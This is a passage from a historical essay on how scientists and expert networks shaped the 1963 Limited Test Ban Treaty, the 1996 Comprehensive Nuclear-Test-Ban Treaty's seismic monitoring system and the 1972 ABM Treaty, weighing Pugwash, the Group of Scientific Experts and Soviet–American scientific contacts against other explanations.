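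In the United Nations' *Disarmament* (1988), the British minister William Waldegrave describes bargaining in Moscow over matters other than the black boxes. The Soviets dropped a condition that would have made the treaty depend on French ratification, which President de Gaulle was certain to refuse. The Americans gave up a provision for peaceful nuclear explosions in exchange for a right to withdraw, which the Senate wanted. The Western draft was identical to one that Britain and the United States had tabled on 27 August 1962, a week before the London conference opened. The substance of the treaty therefore predates the black box proposal, and nothing from the proposal appears in it.

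### What moved the governments

The provision on debris does reflect the influence of science. After the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout from testing harmed anyone, while its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium-90 in the food supply. Scientists outside the commission pressed those questions in public. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests within weeks of Castle Bravo, and Eisenhower complained that May that everybody seemed to think the Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In 1960 Herter reminded his colleagues that international opinion opposed testing. Kennedy's main argument to Khrushchev for the limited ban, in October 1962, was that it would prevent fallout.

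Governments gave up the tests that the public could see and feared, but kept testing underground. We would expect this if public protest explains the treaty, and scientists supplied much of the protesters' evidence. The scientists made a real difference, but it is hard to estimate how much. The sick crew of the Japanese fishing boat would have made headlines without physicists. But someone had to explain that fallout endangered people thousands of kilometres from a test site, and official experts were denying it.

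Concern over fallout cannot explain why the test ban came in 1963, because it was already strong when Khrushchev turned down an atmospheric ban in April 1959, September 1961 and August 1962. Something else changed his mind between August 1962 and July 1963.

Barth and Waldegrave both treat the Cuban missile crisis as the turning point, but it did not lead straight to the treaty. On 28 October 1962, as the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to the question of nuclear proliferation and to a test ban, in a message that the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces. The two sides spent the following winter failing to agree on a comprehensive ban, and by April 1963 the prospects looked bleak.

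Macmillan helped get the talks moving again. He had pressed two American presidents for a ban since 1959, when he took up the idea of an annual quota of inspections and put it to Khrushchev. On 16 March 1963 he urged Kennedy to send a personal envoy to Moscow. They wrote jointly to Khrushchev on 24 April, and he accepted the visit on 8 June. Hailsham later doubted that there would have been an agreement without Britain, but he was praising his own mission, and one of his delegation called Harriman "the great man of the meeting". The record better supports Waldegrave's view that Britain's contribution was the years of pressure beforehand. Norman Cousins, an American editor rather than a scientist, also acted as an intermediary. He met Khrushchev several times and influenced Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June.

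Fear of new nuclear powers gave both leaders a reason to want even a limited treaty. Kennedy said in March 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and he worried most about China. The Soviet leadership worried about West Germany. It was also quarrelling openly with Beijing, and held bitter talks with a Chinese delegation in the same weeks as the test ban negotiations. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people who refused to cooperate. The quarrel had worsened since 1962, so it helps to explain why Khrushchev accepted a limited treaty in 1963 after rejecting one a year before.

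Pugwash seems to have had little effect on the treaty itself. Without the London conference, the same treaty would very probably have been signed in the same summer. British Pugwash claims that the meeting "influenced the signing", which it misdates to October, the month of ratification. The meeting did influence the correspondence between Kennedy and Khrushchev. In late 1961 the Soviet Union had fallen back on national monitoring and rejected foreign inspection, and its offer to host sealed instruments was the first sign that this position might soften. Khrushchev said the idea came from Pugwash. The offer probably helped to keep a comprehensive ban under discussion for another six months, and if the two sides had agreed on inspections, the black boxes would have been in the treaty. But Khrushchev withdrew the offer, and Britain and the United States had already drafted a ban that did not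 need the boxes.

Government scientists may have had more effect on the treaty's omission of underground tests. The inflated earthquake count and the theory of decoupling strengthened the position of American officials who thought an underground ban was unenforceable, while Eisenhower still hoped for one. The error in the count helped turn Washington towards a limited ban three years before Moscow agreed to one, but that does not show it prevented a comprehensive ban, because better data would not have made Khrushchev welcome inspectors.

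The American Joint Chiefs of Staff also set conditions for supporting ratification. The government had to keep up an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing and improve its monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and underground testing became routine.

That September, a working group at the next Pugwash conference, in Dubrovnik, took up the unfinished part. According to the press statement in the proceedings, which Pugwash (1963) circulated to participants and heads of state, the group asked the three powers to exchange their records of explosions and earthquakes, and suggested an international seismological station with staff from several countries. The United States Department of Defense was already funding the underlying science, and in the early 1960s it multiplied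 government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. The discipline had been too weak to support a treaty in 1959, but it grew strong enough to supply the seismic network of the 1996 test ban.

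## The 1996 test ban: government-appointed seismologists designed the monitoring system the treaty adopted

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground explosions as well as the American government had wanted in 1963, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. They estimate that the 170 control posts that experts recommended in 1958, but nobody built, would have done about ten times better than that. Yet governments did not agree to ban underground tests until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996. In the three decades after the 1963 treaty, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The state of the science therefore does not explain the treaty's date, but it does explain much of its content, because the monitoring system came largely from a group of seismologists who had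 been meeting in Geneva since 1976.

### A mandate that left out the political question

The idea for the Group of Scientific Experts came from Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment. In July 1973 they attended a meeting of experts at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva that later became the Conference on Disarmament. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that they left convinced that occasional meetings would produce nothing concrete, and that a lasting group would need a clear mandate from governments. Sweden submitted working papers in March 1976 and a formal proposal in April, and the Conference set up the Group on 22 July. Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist, was at the 1973 meeting and served in the Group until it dissolved, so his history is an insider's, but the papers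 and dates are on the public record.

The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirteenth Meeting* (1976) contains the text that the chairman read out two days before the decision. The Group was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the data they should report, how to send the data, the centres that would process them, and the cost. It could estimate how small an explosion such a system would detect, but it was not to judge whether the system was adequate for verifying a test ban. That judgement belonged to governments, and the Group's responsibility was "purely scientific".

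Member states nominated the experts, and the Conference could invite other members of the United Nations to do the same. Diplomats had removed the word "governmental" from the phrase "governmental scientific experts" during drafting, but the Group still described its members as government-appointed in its reports. Sending an expert did not commit a state to accepting the Group's proposals as adequate. Governments with no intention of giving up testing could therefore take part at little political risk, and both superpowers did.

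In their account of 1958, Richards and Zavales suggest a further reason for the restriction. They argue that the trouble began because officials asked technical experts whether a given ability to detect tests was good enough, which is a political question. The Group worked by consensus, and any expert who disagreed could put his own view in the report.

On the day the chairman read out the mandate, Nigeria's ambassador, B. Akporode Clark, complained of a tendency to turn the Conference into a forum for "endless scientific studies" unconnected to any draft treaty. He was right in the near term, as the Cold War ended before anyone negotiated a treaty based on the Group's work.

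### From telex to continuous data

The Group settled on a basic design by March 1978. More than 50 existing or planned stations would report to international data centres over the telecommunications system that the world's weather services already used. Each station would send two kinds of data. Level I was a short routine message about every signal the station detected, typically ten or more a day, with its arrival time, frequency and strength. Level II was the full record of the ground's movement, sent only on request. The division reflected the technology of the time, when analysts read the seismograms by eye and sent the results by telex.

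Experts from 30 states, including China as an observer, took part in the Group's work between 1980 and 1984. The Group's third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) described the remaining obstacles. Most good stations were in the northern hemisphere, and the Group had no significant experience of sending data from Africa, South America or Antarctica. Reading signals by hand put a heavy load on the participating institutes. The experts agreed that only a worldwide trial could show how well the network would perform, because calculation alone was not enough.

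The Group of Scientific Experts ran three trials of the monitoring system. Dahlman, who chaired the Group from 1983, describes them in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013). In the first, late in 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries reported Level I data, mostly on earthquakes, to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The second, in 1991, had similar participation, but the stations also sent full records over fast links, and a fourth centre opened in Canberra. By then the exchange amounted to 3.1 megabytes a day.

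After 1991 the Group split the network into about 50 primary stations, which would send digital data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations, which would supply data on request. It also replaced the several data centres with one. The third trial began in January 1995 with a prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, and continued until early 2000, well after the treaty was signed. Dahlman counts 60 participating countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, short of the planned 58 and 93. The prototype centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, or more than fifty a day. Its staff then passed their software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

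### What the treaty took over

The Conference began negotiating the treaty in January 1994. Under their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, the negotiators had to take the Group's work into account. They set out the resulting International Monitoring System in the treaty's Protocol, which lists each station.

| | Group's design, 1978 | Third trial, 1995–2000 | Treaty, 1996 |
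|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | more than 50 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary |
| Data centres | several | one, in Arlington | one, in Vienna |
| Hydroacoustic stations (sound in the oceans) | none | some | 11 |
| Infrasound stations (very low sound in the air) | none | some | 60 |
| Radionuclide stations (radioactive particles and gases) | none | some | 80, with 16 laboratories |

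The seismic part of the treaty closely follows the system used in the third trial, including its two tiers of stations and single data centre. The centre, in Vienna, collects and analyses signals, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. This limit also came from the Group, which avoided political judgements and had described its system from the start as a way to help states with their own verification.

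The Group's experts had much less to do with the other three networks. The Conference had limited the Group to seismology for what Dahlman calls "political reasons", although he says the seismic system served as a template for the rest. He says infrasound monitoring and the detection of radioactive gases were at an early stage when the negotiators included them. This counts against the claim that such a treaty needs decades of preparation, since the negotiators adopted methods that nobody had tested on anything like the scale of the seismic system.

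The treaty also allows on-site inspections, with no annual quota like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev had argued over. Thirty of the 51 members of an executive council must approve each inspection. Peter Marshall, a British member of the Group, had discussed the concept of inspection at a workshop in Sicily in November 1993.

The Group is a good example of Haas's claim that experts gain lasting influence by taking posts in the institutions they helped to design. Dahlman led the treaty organisation's working group on verification from 1996 to 2006, according to the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank. The Norwegian delegate Svein Mykkeltveit joined the same work in 1997 and stayed until 2019, according to his institute, NORSAR. The Group fits Haas's definition of an epistemic community less well in one respect, because the definition requires a shared policy aim and the Group's mandate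 excluded one.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

While the Group prepared its second trial, a few American and Soviet scientists set up a much smaller network without waiting for their governments to agree. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by participants. Its central Soviet figure was Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power the following March.

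Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and extended the moratorium through 1986. President Reagan declined to join it. Two months into the moratorium, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own privately funded laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, saying, "We do not need anyone's permission to make it."

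In May 1986 Velikhov and Frank von Hippel, a physicist who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, held a workshop in Moscow. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organisation and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov obtained the permission he needed over a weekend and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

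The instruments recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes. These frequencies can reveal small tests that earthquake waves would otherwise hide. In a Norwegian record from 14 September 1979, waves from a distant earthquake dominate the low frequencies, but a Soviet test of half a kiloton stands out as a sharp spike at higher ones. The joint team also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the local rock carries seismic waves. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years later.

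None of this can have caused the moratorium, which was already nine months old when Cochran made his proposal. Velikhov could have influenced the decision in private, and he had discussed arms control with senior American physicists before 1985. But von Hippel and his co-authors describe no conversation in which he recommended a halt. Gorbachev had other reasons to stop testing. Khrushchev had tried a moratorium in 1958, and a new one appealed to the Western peace movement and saved money. Evangelista includes restraints on testing among the "successes and partial successes" of the transnational scientists and activists, but he says the Soviet memory of the Second World War also created pressure for restraint.

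The evidence on inspection is better. In 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow even one more foreign visit a year than he had offered, but in 1986 American scientists were living and working near the main Soviet test site within ten weeks of asking. On 15 August, five weeks after the scientists arrived, the Soviet delegation in Geneva presented the Conference with its own proposal on exchanging Level II data. Velikhov brought three members of Congress to one of the stations in 1987. In July 1989 he borrowed a Soviet cruiser for a day so that American and Soviet physicists could test whether radiation detectors could detect the nuclear warhead on board.

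The seismic project may have taught Soviet officials that they could admit foreigners without losing important secrets, or Gorbachev may already have decided on openness and used the project to advertise it. The timing is consistent with both accounts, but the speed of the approval favours the second, since a reluctant government would hardly have agreed over a weekend. Even so, Velikhov and Cochran gave Gorbachev a concrete way to act on the policy, and without them openness about nuclear testing would probably have come later and in a different form.

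### Why the treaty waited for the end of the Cold War

Governments had a chance to use the Group's design almost as soon as it existed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated on a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980, but let the talks lapse. Reagan then had no interest in a ban. His administration wanted a new generation of accurate missiles, and a ban would have made it harder to design new warheads. A monitoring system could address the objection that the other side would cheat, but it gave officials who wanted to go on testing no reason to stop.

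The work in Kazakhstan reached American politics through Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop. He worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The House of Representatives passed it in August 1986, but the Senate did not agree to a moratorium for another six years. By the time President George H. W. Bush signed one into law in October 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed. The law also required the government to open negotiations on a complete ban. The timing of the votes suggests that the scientists' demonstration helped persuade legislators who were already sympathetic, but that the rest would not agree until the rivalry with the Soviet Union ended.

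VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the Group with keeping the idea of a full ban alive in the years when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verification, was proposing a similar group for nuclear disarmament, so it had a reason to praise the model. Its narrower claim, that scientists can prepare a verification system before any negotiation starts, is well supported. Without the Group, governments would probably still have banned underground tests in the mid-1990s, since the pressure to do so came from elsewhere. But they would have had no tested seismic network to write into the Protocol. They might have left its design until after signature, or negotiated for longer and risked losing the chance to agree a ban.

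### A working network for a treaty that is not in force

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996, but it will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them still had not done so in July 2026, von Hippel and colleagues report. One is the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no nuclear-armed state except North Korea has conducted a declared test since 1998.

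A preparatory commission in Vienna has built most of the network anyway and runs it. Console puts the flow of data at 36 gigabytes a day, more than ten thousand times the volume of the 1991 trial. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of about a kiloton or less and took place before many stations were finished. An older seismic array in Norway, paid for by the United States, had recorded every American and Soviet test, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's description of a book on the array. People checked its readings against the two countries' records after the Cold War.

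Dahlman points out that universities and earthquake agencies have since installed many stations as good as the treaty's own, and that together these stations can monitor a given area far more closely than the official network alone. A treaty that lists its stations by name may therefore become outdated as the science advances.

The monitoring system still has difficulty with very small explosions. Both Trump administrations have accused Russia and China of carrying out small nuclear tests. Von Hippel and colleagues say that Washington has offered no evidence for the claim about Russia, and that its seismic evidence about China is ambiguous. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate ambiguous tremors, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force.

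## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: American scientists persuaded Soviet colleagues that defences were dangerous

Seismologists gave governments a way to check a test ban, but on missile defence scientists offered an argument with an odd implication, that each superpower would be safer if it left its own cities open to nuclear attack. American scientists had been pressing this argument on Soviet colleagues for eight years when President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. The treaty came close to requiring both countries to leave their cities undefended.

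### How a shield can make war more likely

Suppose side B has 1,000 nuclear warheads, and side A will not attack if it expects at least 200 of them to land on it. If A struck first, it could destroy 700 of B's warheads on the ground. B could still fire back the other 300, so A does not attack. Then A builds a defence that can shoot down 300 warheads. The table gives the number that would land on A.

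| | B fires before A attacks | B fires after A has destroyed 700 |
|---|---|---|
| A has no defence | 1,000 | 300 |
| A's defence stops 300 | 700 | 0 |

The defence achieves little against a full attack, since 700 warheads would still arrive, but it can stop everything B has left after a first strike. A is therefore tempted to strike first in a crisis, and B, knowing this, has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. Arms control theorists call the absence of such temptations crisis stability.

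B also has a reason to build more weapons. Let N be the number of B's warheads, f the share that A's first strike destroys, d the number that A's defence stops, and m the number that must land to deter A. B then needs

N(1 − f) − d ≥ m, or N ≥ (m + d) / (1 − f)

With f = 0.7, d = 300 and m = 200, B needs 1,667 warheads, so a defence that stops 300 leads B to add 667. A then faces a much larger force and has a reason to expand its own arsenal and defence. Arms race stability is the condition in which neither side gains by building more, and strategic stability covers both conditions.

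The result depends on how many of B's warheads would survive an attack. If A could destroy only 700 warheads however many B owned, B would need 1,200. If B hid enough missiles in submarines for half its warheads to survive, its original 1,000 would be enough. Defending B's missile silos would also help, because more of its weapons would survive for a reply. The argument is therefore much stronger against defending cities than against defending silos.

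American physicists told senior Soviet physicists that missile defences would be futile, because simple countermeasures would defeat them, and counterproductive, because they would still set off an arms race, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. Even an ineffective defence can set off an arms race because weapons take years to build and B cannot test A's defence, so B will plan for the case in which it works. Suppose A's shield would really stop only 30 warheads. If B fears that it would stop 300, it adds the 667 warheads anyway, and A ends up facing 1,667 warheads with almost no protection.

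### An American idea

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces this way of thinking to an American epistemic community that formed in the 1950s. Some members were economists and mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, where Albert Wohlstetter's studies of how easily an enemy could destroy bombers and missiles on the ground made vulnerability the central question. Others were physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories. Jerome Wiesner was staff director of a 1957 government study of nuclear defence, which convinced him that the United States could not avoid an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war, however much it spent on defence. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control. A book version sold 20,000 copies and went into a second printing, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

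Adler argues that the American government adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union, and that they became "the seed of the ABM regime". He describes the community as a collection of factions united mainly by opposition to common rivals. He quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who says that most American officers found the theories odd, partly because they seemed to imply that the country should not defend its cities even if it could.

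Soviet officers had even less reason to like the idea. In the early 1960s their plans called for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent. A military that plans to strike first will see defences against a weakened retaliation as an advantage.

### Changing minds in private

In late January 1964 Pugwash met at Udaipur in India. Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, was deeply sceptical. Later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him both before and after those meetings credited them with the change.

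Evangelista assembled most of this evidence for *Unarmed Forces* (1999), his book on how networks of scientists and activists influenced Soviet policy. The 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum relies largely on the book and treats Millionshchikov's change of mind as highly likely, though it notes that accounts of his views vary. The two witnesses' accounts call for some caution because both had wanted to persuade him. But they described one man's opinion at two known dates, which is more evidence than historians have for most claims about Pugwash.

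The large conferences were too short for this kind of persuasion. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, which Paul Doty led on the American side, was smaller and met for ten years, starting in 1965. The mathematician Jeremy Stone, later director of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty.

Soviet scientists could have learned the argument from American journals, but those explained why an American shield would be bad for America. In private conversations, Americans could explain why a Soviet shield would be bad for the Soviet Union, and raise the subject again when the first attempt failed. The case study adds that a Soviet scientist who knew the Americans personally could believe they were sincere. Evangelista also found Soviet citizens who had turned against missile defence without going to any meeting, by thinking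 it through themselves or reading American authors, but he considers them unusually independent. Most of Millionshchikov's colleagues would probably have turned against missile defence later, or not at all, if they had never met the Americans.

### From Glassboro to the negotiating table

Persuading the Soviet government took longer. In November 1964 it paraded a new interceptor missile, which NATO called Galosh, and began building a defensive system around Moscow. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara told Kosygin that the United States would answer a Soviet defence by adding offensive missiles. Kosygin replied that defending one's country was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. More than three years after Udaipur, Kosygin either had not heard the scientists' argument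 or did not accept it.

By then, Soviet scientists were making the argument to other Soviet citizens. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading scientist in the Soviet delegation argued for limits on missile defence and a military official argued against them. The dispute reached political leaders. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group. In 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, after Nixon had replaced Johnson.

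By then the Americans had their own missile defence programme. Johnson had wanted a treaty partly to avoid paying for missile defences, but he also feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States alone held back. In September 1967 his administration announced Sentinel, a light defence with fifteen sites in the continental United States. Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites intended mainly to protect missile silos. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote.

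Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows how that vote changed the American negotiating position. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, did not object to missile defence, and thought American electronics would produce a better system than the Soviets could build. But when they saw that Congress would not pay for twelve sites, they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the number Congress would allow. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted strict limits because, like the scientists, they thought defences were destabilising. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle.

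The Soviet negotiators then wanted a deal on missile defence that left their offensive missiles largely unrestricted. In the compromise of 20 May 1971, the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with some limits on offensive weapons. Laird and Packard had come to regret the April offer, because Congress now seemed willing to pay for four sites around missile fields. For much of 1971 the American delegation asked for four sites to the Soviets' one, and then for two to one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers and got them.

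Within three years of Glassboro, the Soviet government went from arguing for missile defence to accepting very low limits on it. If scientists caused any change in Soviet policy that would not have happened without them, it was this one.

### What the treaty contains

The treaty's preamble states both parts of the theory, that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms and would reduce the risk of nuclear war. Its binding provisions are more specific.

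| Provision | What it required | Connection with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Article I | No defence of the whole country, and no base for one | Retaliation would always get through |
| Article III | At most two sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each | Defences stayed small, and one of them protected weapons |
| Article V | No development, testing or deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers | Neither side could prepare a system that it could expand quickly |
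| Article VI | No converting other missiles into interceptors; new early-warning radars only at the edge of the country, facing outward | Neither side could build a national defence in disguise |
| Article XII | Each side would use satellites and its own other means of monitoring, without interference | Verification without inspectors |
| Article XV | Unlimited duration, but a right to leave on six months' notice if "supreme interests" were at stake | None: opponents of the argument insisted on it |

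A 1974 protocol cut each country's allowance to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished its site in North Dakota but shut it down in 1976, a few months after it opened. At best, 100 interceptors could have stopped about one in sixteen of the 1,618 land-based missiles that the accompanying agreement allowed the Soviet Union.

Article I bans a national missile defence, however cheap, which follows directly from the theory that defences are dangerous. A government that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to write it. But the sites in Article III are easier to explain by what each government already had. The Soviets had a system around Moscow, the Americans were building one around missile silos, and the treaty allowed each country one site of each kind.

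The scientists' supporters in Washington had also wanted a ban on all missile defences, which would have been easier to verify because any test would have been a violation. The treaty instead allowed tests at agreed ranges and left laboratory research alone. Soviet negotiators and the American supporters of strict limits thought the withdrawal clause unnecessary, but the Pentagon and the National Security Council staff insisted on it. Maurer's explanation is that American supporters of the treaty who thought defences inherently dangerous got limits at once, while those who wanted an American advantage could use the years of restraint to improve the technology and leave the treaty later.

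Neither government applied the theory to offensive weapons with the same rigour. Missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target, let an attacker destroy more silos with fewer launchers. In the worked example, this raises f. If f rises from 0.7 to 0.8, only 200 of B's warheads survive, which is the bare minimum even if A has no defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, reports that the Nixon administration expected to have about 3,200 such warheads after the offensive agreement expired in 1977, and cited them as a continuing American lead. He argues that the search for strategic stability does not fully explain why the superpowers negotiated. Nixon used the language of the arms controllers in his speech to Congress after the summit, but he privately doubted the agreements and accepted them because he could not get funds for new weapons.

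### Four other explanations

Soviet leaders may have thought that missile defence would not work. Their own projects had failed, internal assessments were discouraging, and neither country planned to build a system that could stop a full attack by the other. In that case they gave up almost nothing by signing the treaty. But some Soviet weapons designers were still hopeful. Von Hippel and colleagues report that in the late 1960s one institute suggested shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams. If the leaders did doubt missile defence, their doubts came from technical advisers, who were also scientists. Scientists would then have influenced the leaders, but not through Pugwash, the route that Millionshchikov's admirers have in mind.

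Soviet leaders may instead have wanted an agreement of almost any kind. Adler lists several motives, including making parity with the United States permanent, improving relations with the West and saving money for the civilian economy. Cameron, citing the historian Vladislav Zubok, adds a wish to turn military strength into prestige. These motives explain why Moscow wanted a treaty, but not why it accepted such tight limits on defences. The 2022 case study argues that leaders who still expected defences to work would not have given them up for better relations.

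American officials were also making the scientists' argument. McNamara put it to Kosygin at Glassboro, and the Soviets agreed to negotiate about a year later, so the timing fits the influence of officials at least as well as that of Pugwash. But Moscow did not trust an American defence secretary. Through the scientists' contacts, a senior Soviet colleague could tell the leadership that the American reasoning was sound.

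The weakness of the American programme explains the offer of April 1970 better than it explains the Soviet response. If Congress was going to stop Safeguard anyway, Moscow had little reason to make concessions in return for a limit. But Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were well ahead in technology, and missile defence was the subject that worried them most in the talks. Kosygin had defended such systems when only his own country was building one, three months before the United States announced Sentinel. A government can fear a rival's defences without any theory from scientists. The scientists could have mattered more in persuading Soviet leaders to give up their own defences, but the Soviet Union had to give up very little, since it kept its one working system.

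There is little evidence from inside the Soviet government to help choose between these explanations. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes of an interview, records that he had worked in the Soviet archives and that they held less than one might hope. His case rests on the scientists' access to officials and on timing. Pugwash participants knew Brezhnev, Kosygin or members of the commission that handled arms control, or worked under people who did. One Soviet participant was an agent of the KGB, the state security service, and could have reported what he heard. Soviet officials began to use the scientists' reasoning in public and in private talks with Americans during the years when the scientists were promoting it. But they might have used it because they knew that American negotiators would respond to it. Soviet military thinking was also moving towards deterrence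 from the mid-1960s, largely for the military's own reasons, which would have made the argument easier to accept.

The American half of the story is better documented. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who spoke in public on defence issues opposed the programme. Scientists testified against it in Congress, and protesters campaigned against it. Knopf (2018), who has studied these and other protests, finds in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* that such movements can put a subject on the agenda but have little influence on the details once negotiations begin. However, the 1969 Senate vote on Safeguard was a tie, so a little influence could have decided it, and the result led Laird and Packard to accept low limits. The senators who opposed Safeguard objected mainly to its cost and the likelihood that it would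 fail, so they could vote against it without believing that a working shield would be dangerous.

*A US-centric History of Physicists' Nuclear Disarmament Advocacy* (von Hippel, 2023) credits physicists with stopping a race between defences and offences from 1967 to 1972. This claim is strongest for their work in Washington. Without them, Nixon's government would probably have asked for a much larger American missile defence system, and the talks might have produced high limits or no limits.

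### An even bet

The 2022 case study concentrates on the Soviet side and treats two readings as about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers were all pessimistic about missile defence, so the leaders would have accepted limits whether or not they thought defences dangerous. In the second, which is Evangelista's view, enough misplaced optimism remained that the leaders needed another reason to give up defences, and the scientists' argument that defences were dangerous gave them one. The study concludes that the scientists probably influenced Soviet leaders' attitudes and plausibly made the difference to their decision. It calls the case a "big win" for Track II diplomacy.

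In the comments, one reader objected that the study concluded such talks could have very large effects, even though it rated its evidence that scientists had influenced the government as weak and described leaders who were already disposed to agree. He asked for probabilities. Another, a doctoral student working on the history of arms control, asked whether the discussions had been necessary or merely helpful, since the agreement had also required official negotiations and a private channel between Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He also mentioned that, according to newer research, many American policymakers never accepted parity and kept seeking an advantage.

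The author replied that Pugwash mattered because it led the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, but admitted spending little time on the details of the talks. In Maurer's account, the Americans made the proposal for very low limits, in April 1970. The scientists could still have helped Moscow accept it so quickly, though this is a smaller claim than the author's.

The study's own odds allow a rough estimate of the chance that the scientists were decisive in Moscow. If the two readings are equally likely, that chance is no more than one half, and it is lower if the leaders might have taken the idea from McNamara or never taken it seriously. If there are two chances in three that the scientists were the ones who convinced the leaders, it falls to about one in three. That is high for a few dozen people with little money, but it also means that the Soviet Union would more likely than not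 have signed a similar treaty without them.

### Thirty years in law

The treaty at first withstood challenges well, even from the governments that had signed it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration planned a defence based partly in space, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and argued that the treaty allowed tests of some new technologies. A committee of Soviet scientists wrote to ask whether their American colleagues had changed their minds about missile defence. Stone and von Hippel replied for the Federation of American Scientists that they wanted the treaty "strengthened rather than weakened".

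The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Article VI required such radars to be at the edge of the country. In 1987 Velikhov arranged for visiting Americans to inspect it. They judged that it was for early warning and could not have directed interceptors. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down.

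The 1960s argument held that defences were futile and that they would prompt the other side to build more missiles, but in the same years these two claims came into conflict. Gorbachev refused to cut offensive missiles unless Reagan kept his programme within the treaty. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued that the American system would never have military significance, so the Soviet Union did not need more missiles to counter it and could drop the condition. Physics Today reports that the leadership endorsed this view two weeks later, which opened the way to deep cuts.

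According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), Soviet diplomats had meanwhile used the American idea of strategic stability, in its older sense of mutual vulnerability, to try to constrain Reagan's nuclear build-up. The phrase entered the preamble of START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. By then critics in the United States were attacking the idea itself. The Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* argued that defences would strengthen stability, because both sides could then rely on weapons that threatened nobody. In the worked example, two countries with 300 warheads each, and defences that stopped 300, could not harm each other. The difficulty is getting there from 1,000 warheads without passing through the stage at which striking first would bring an advantage.

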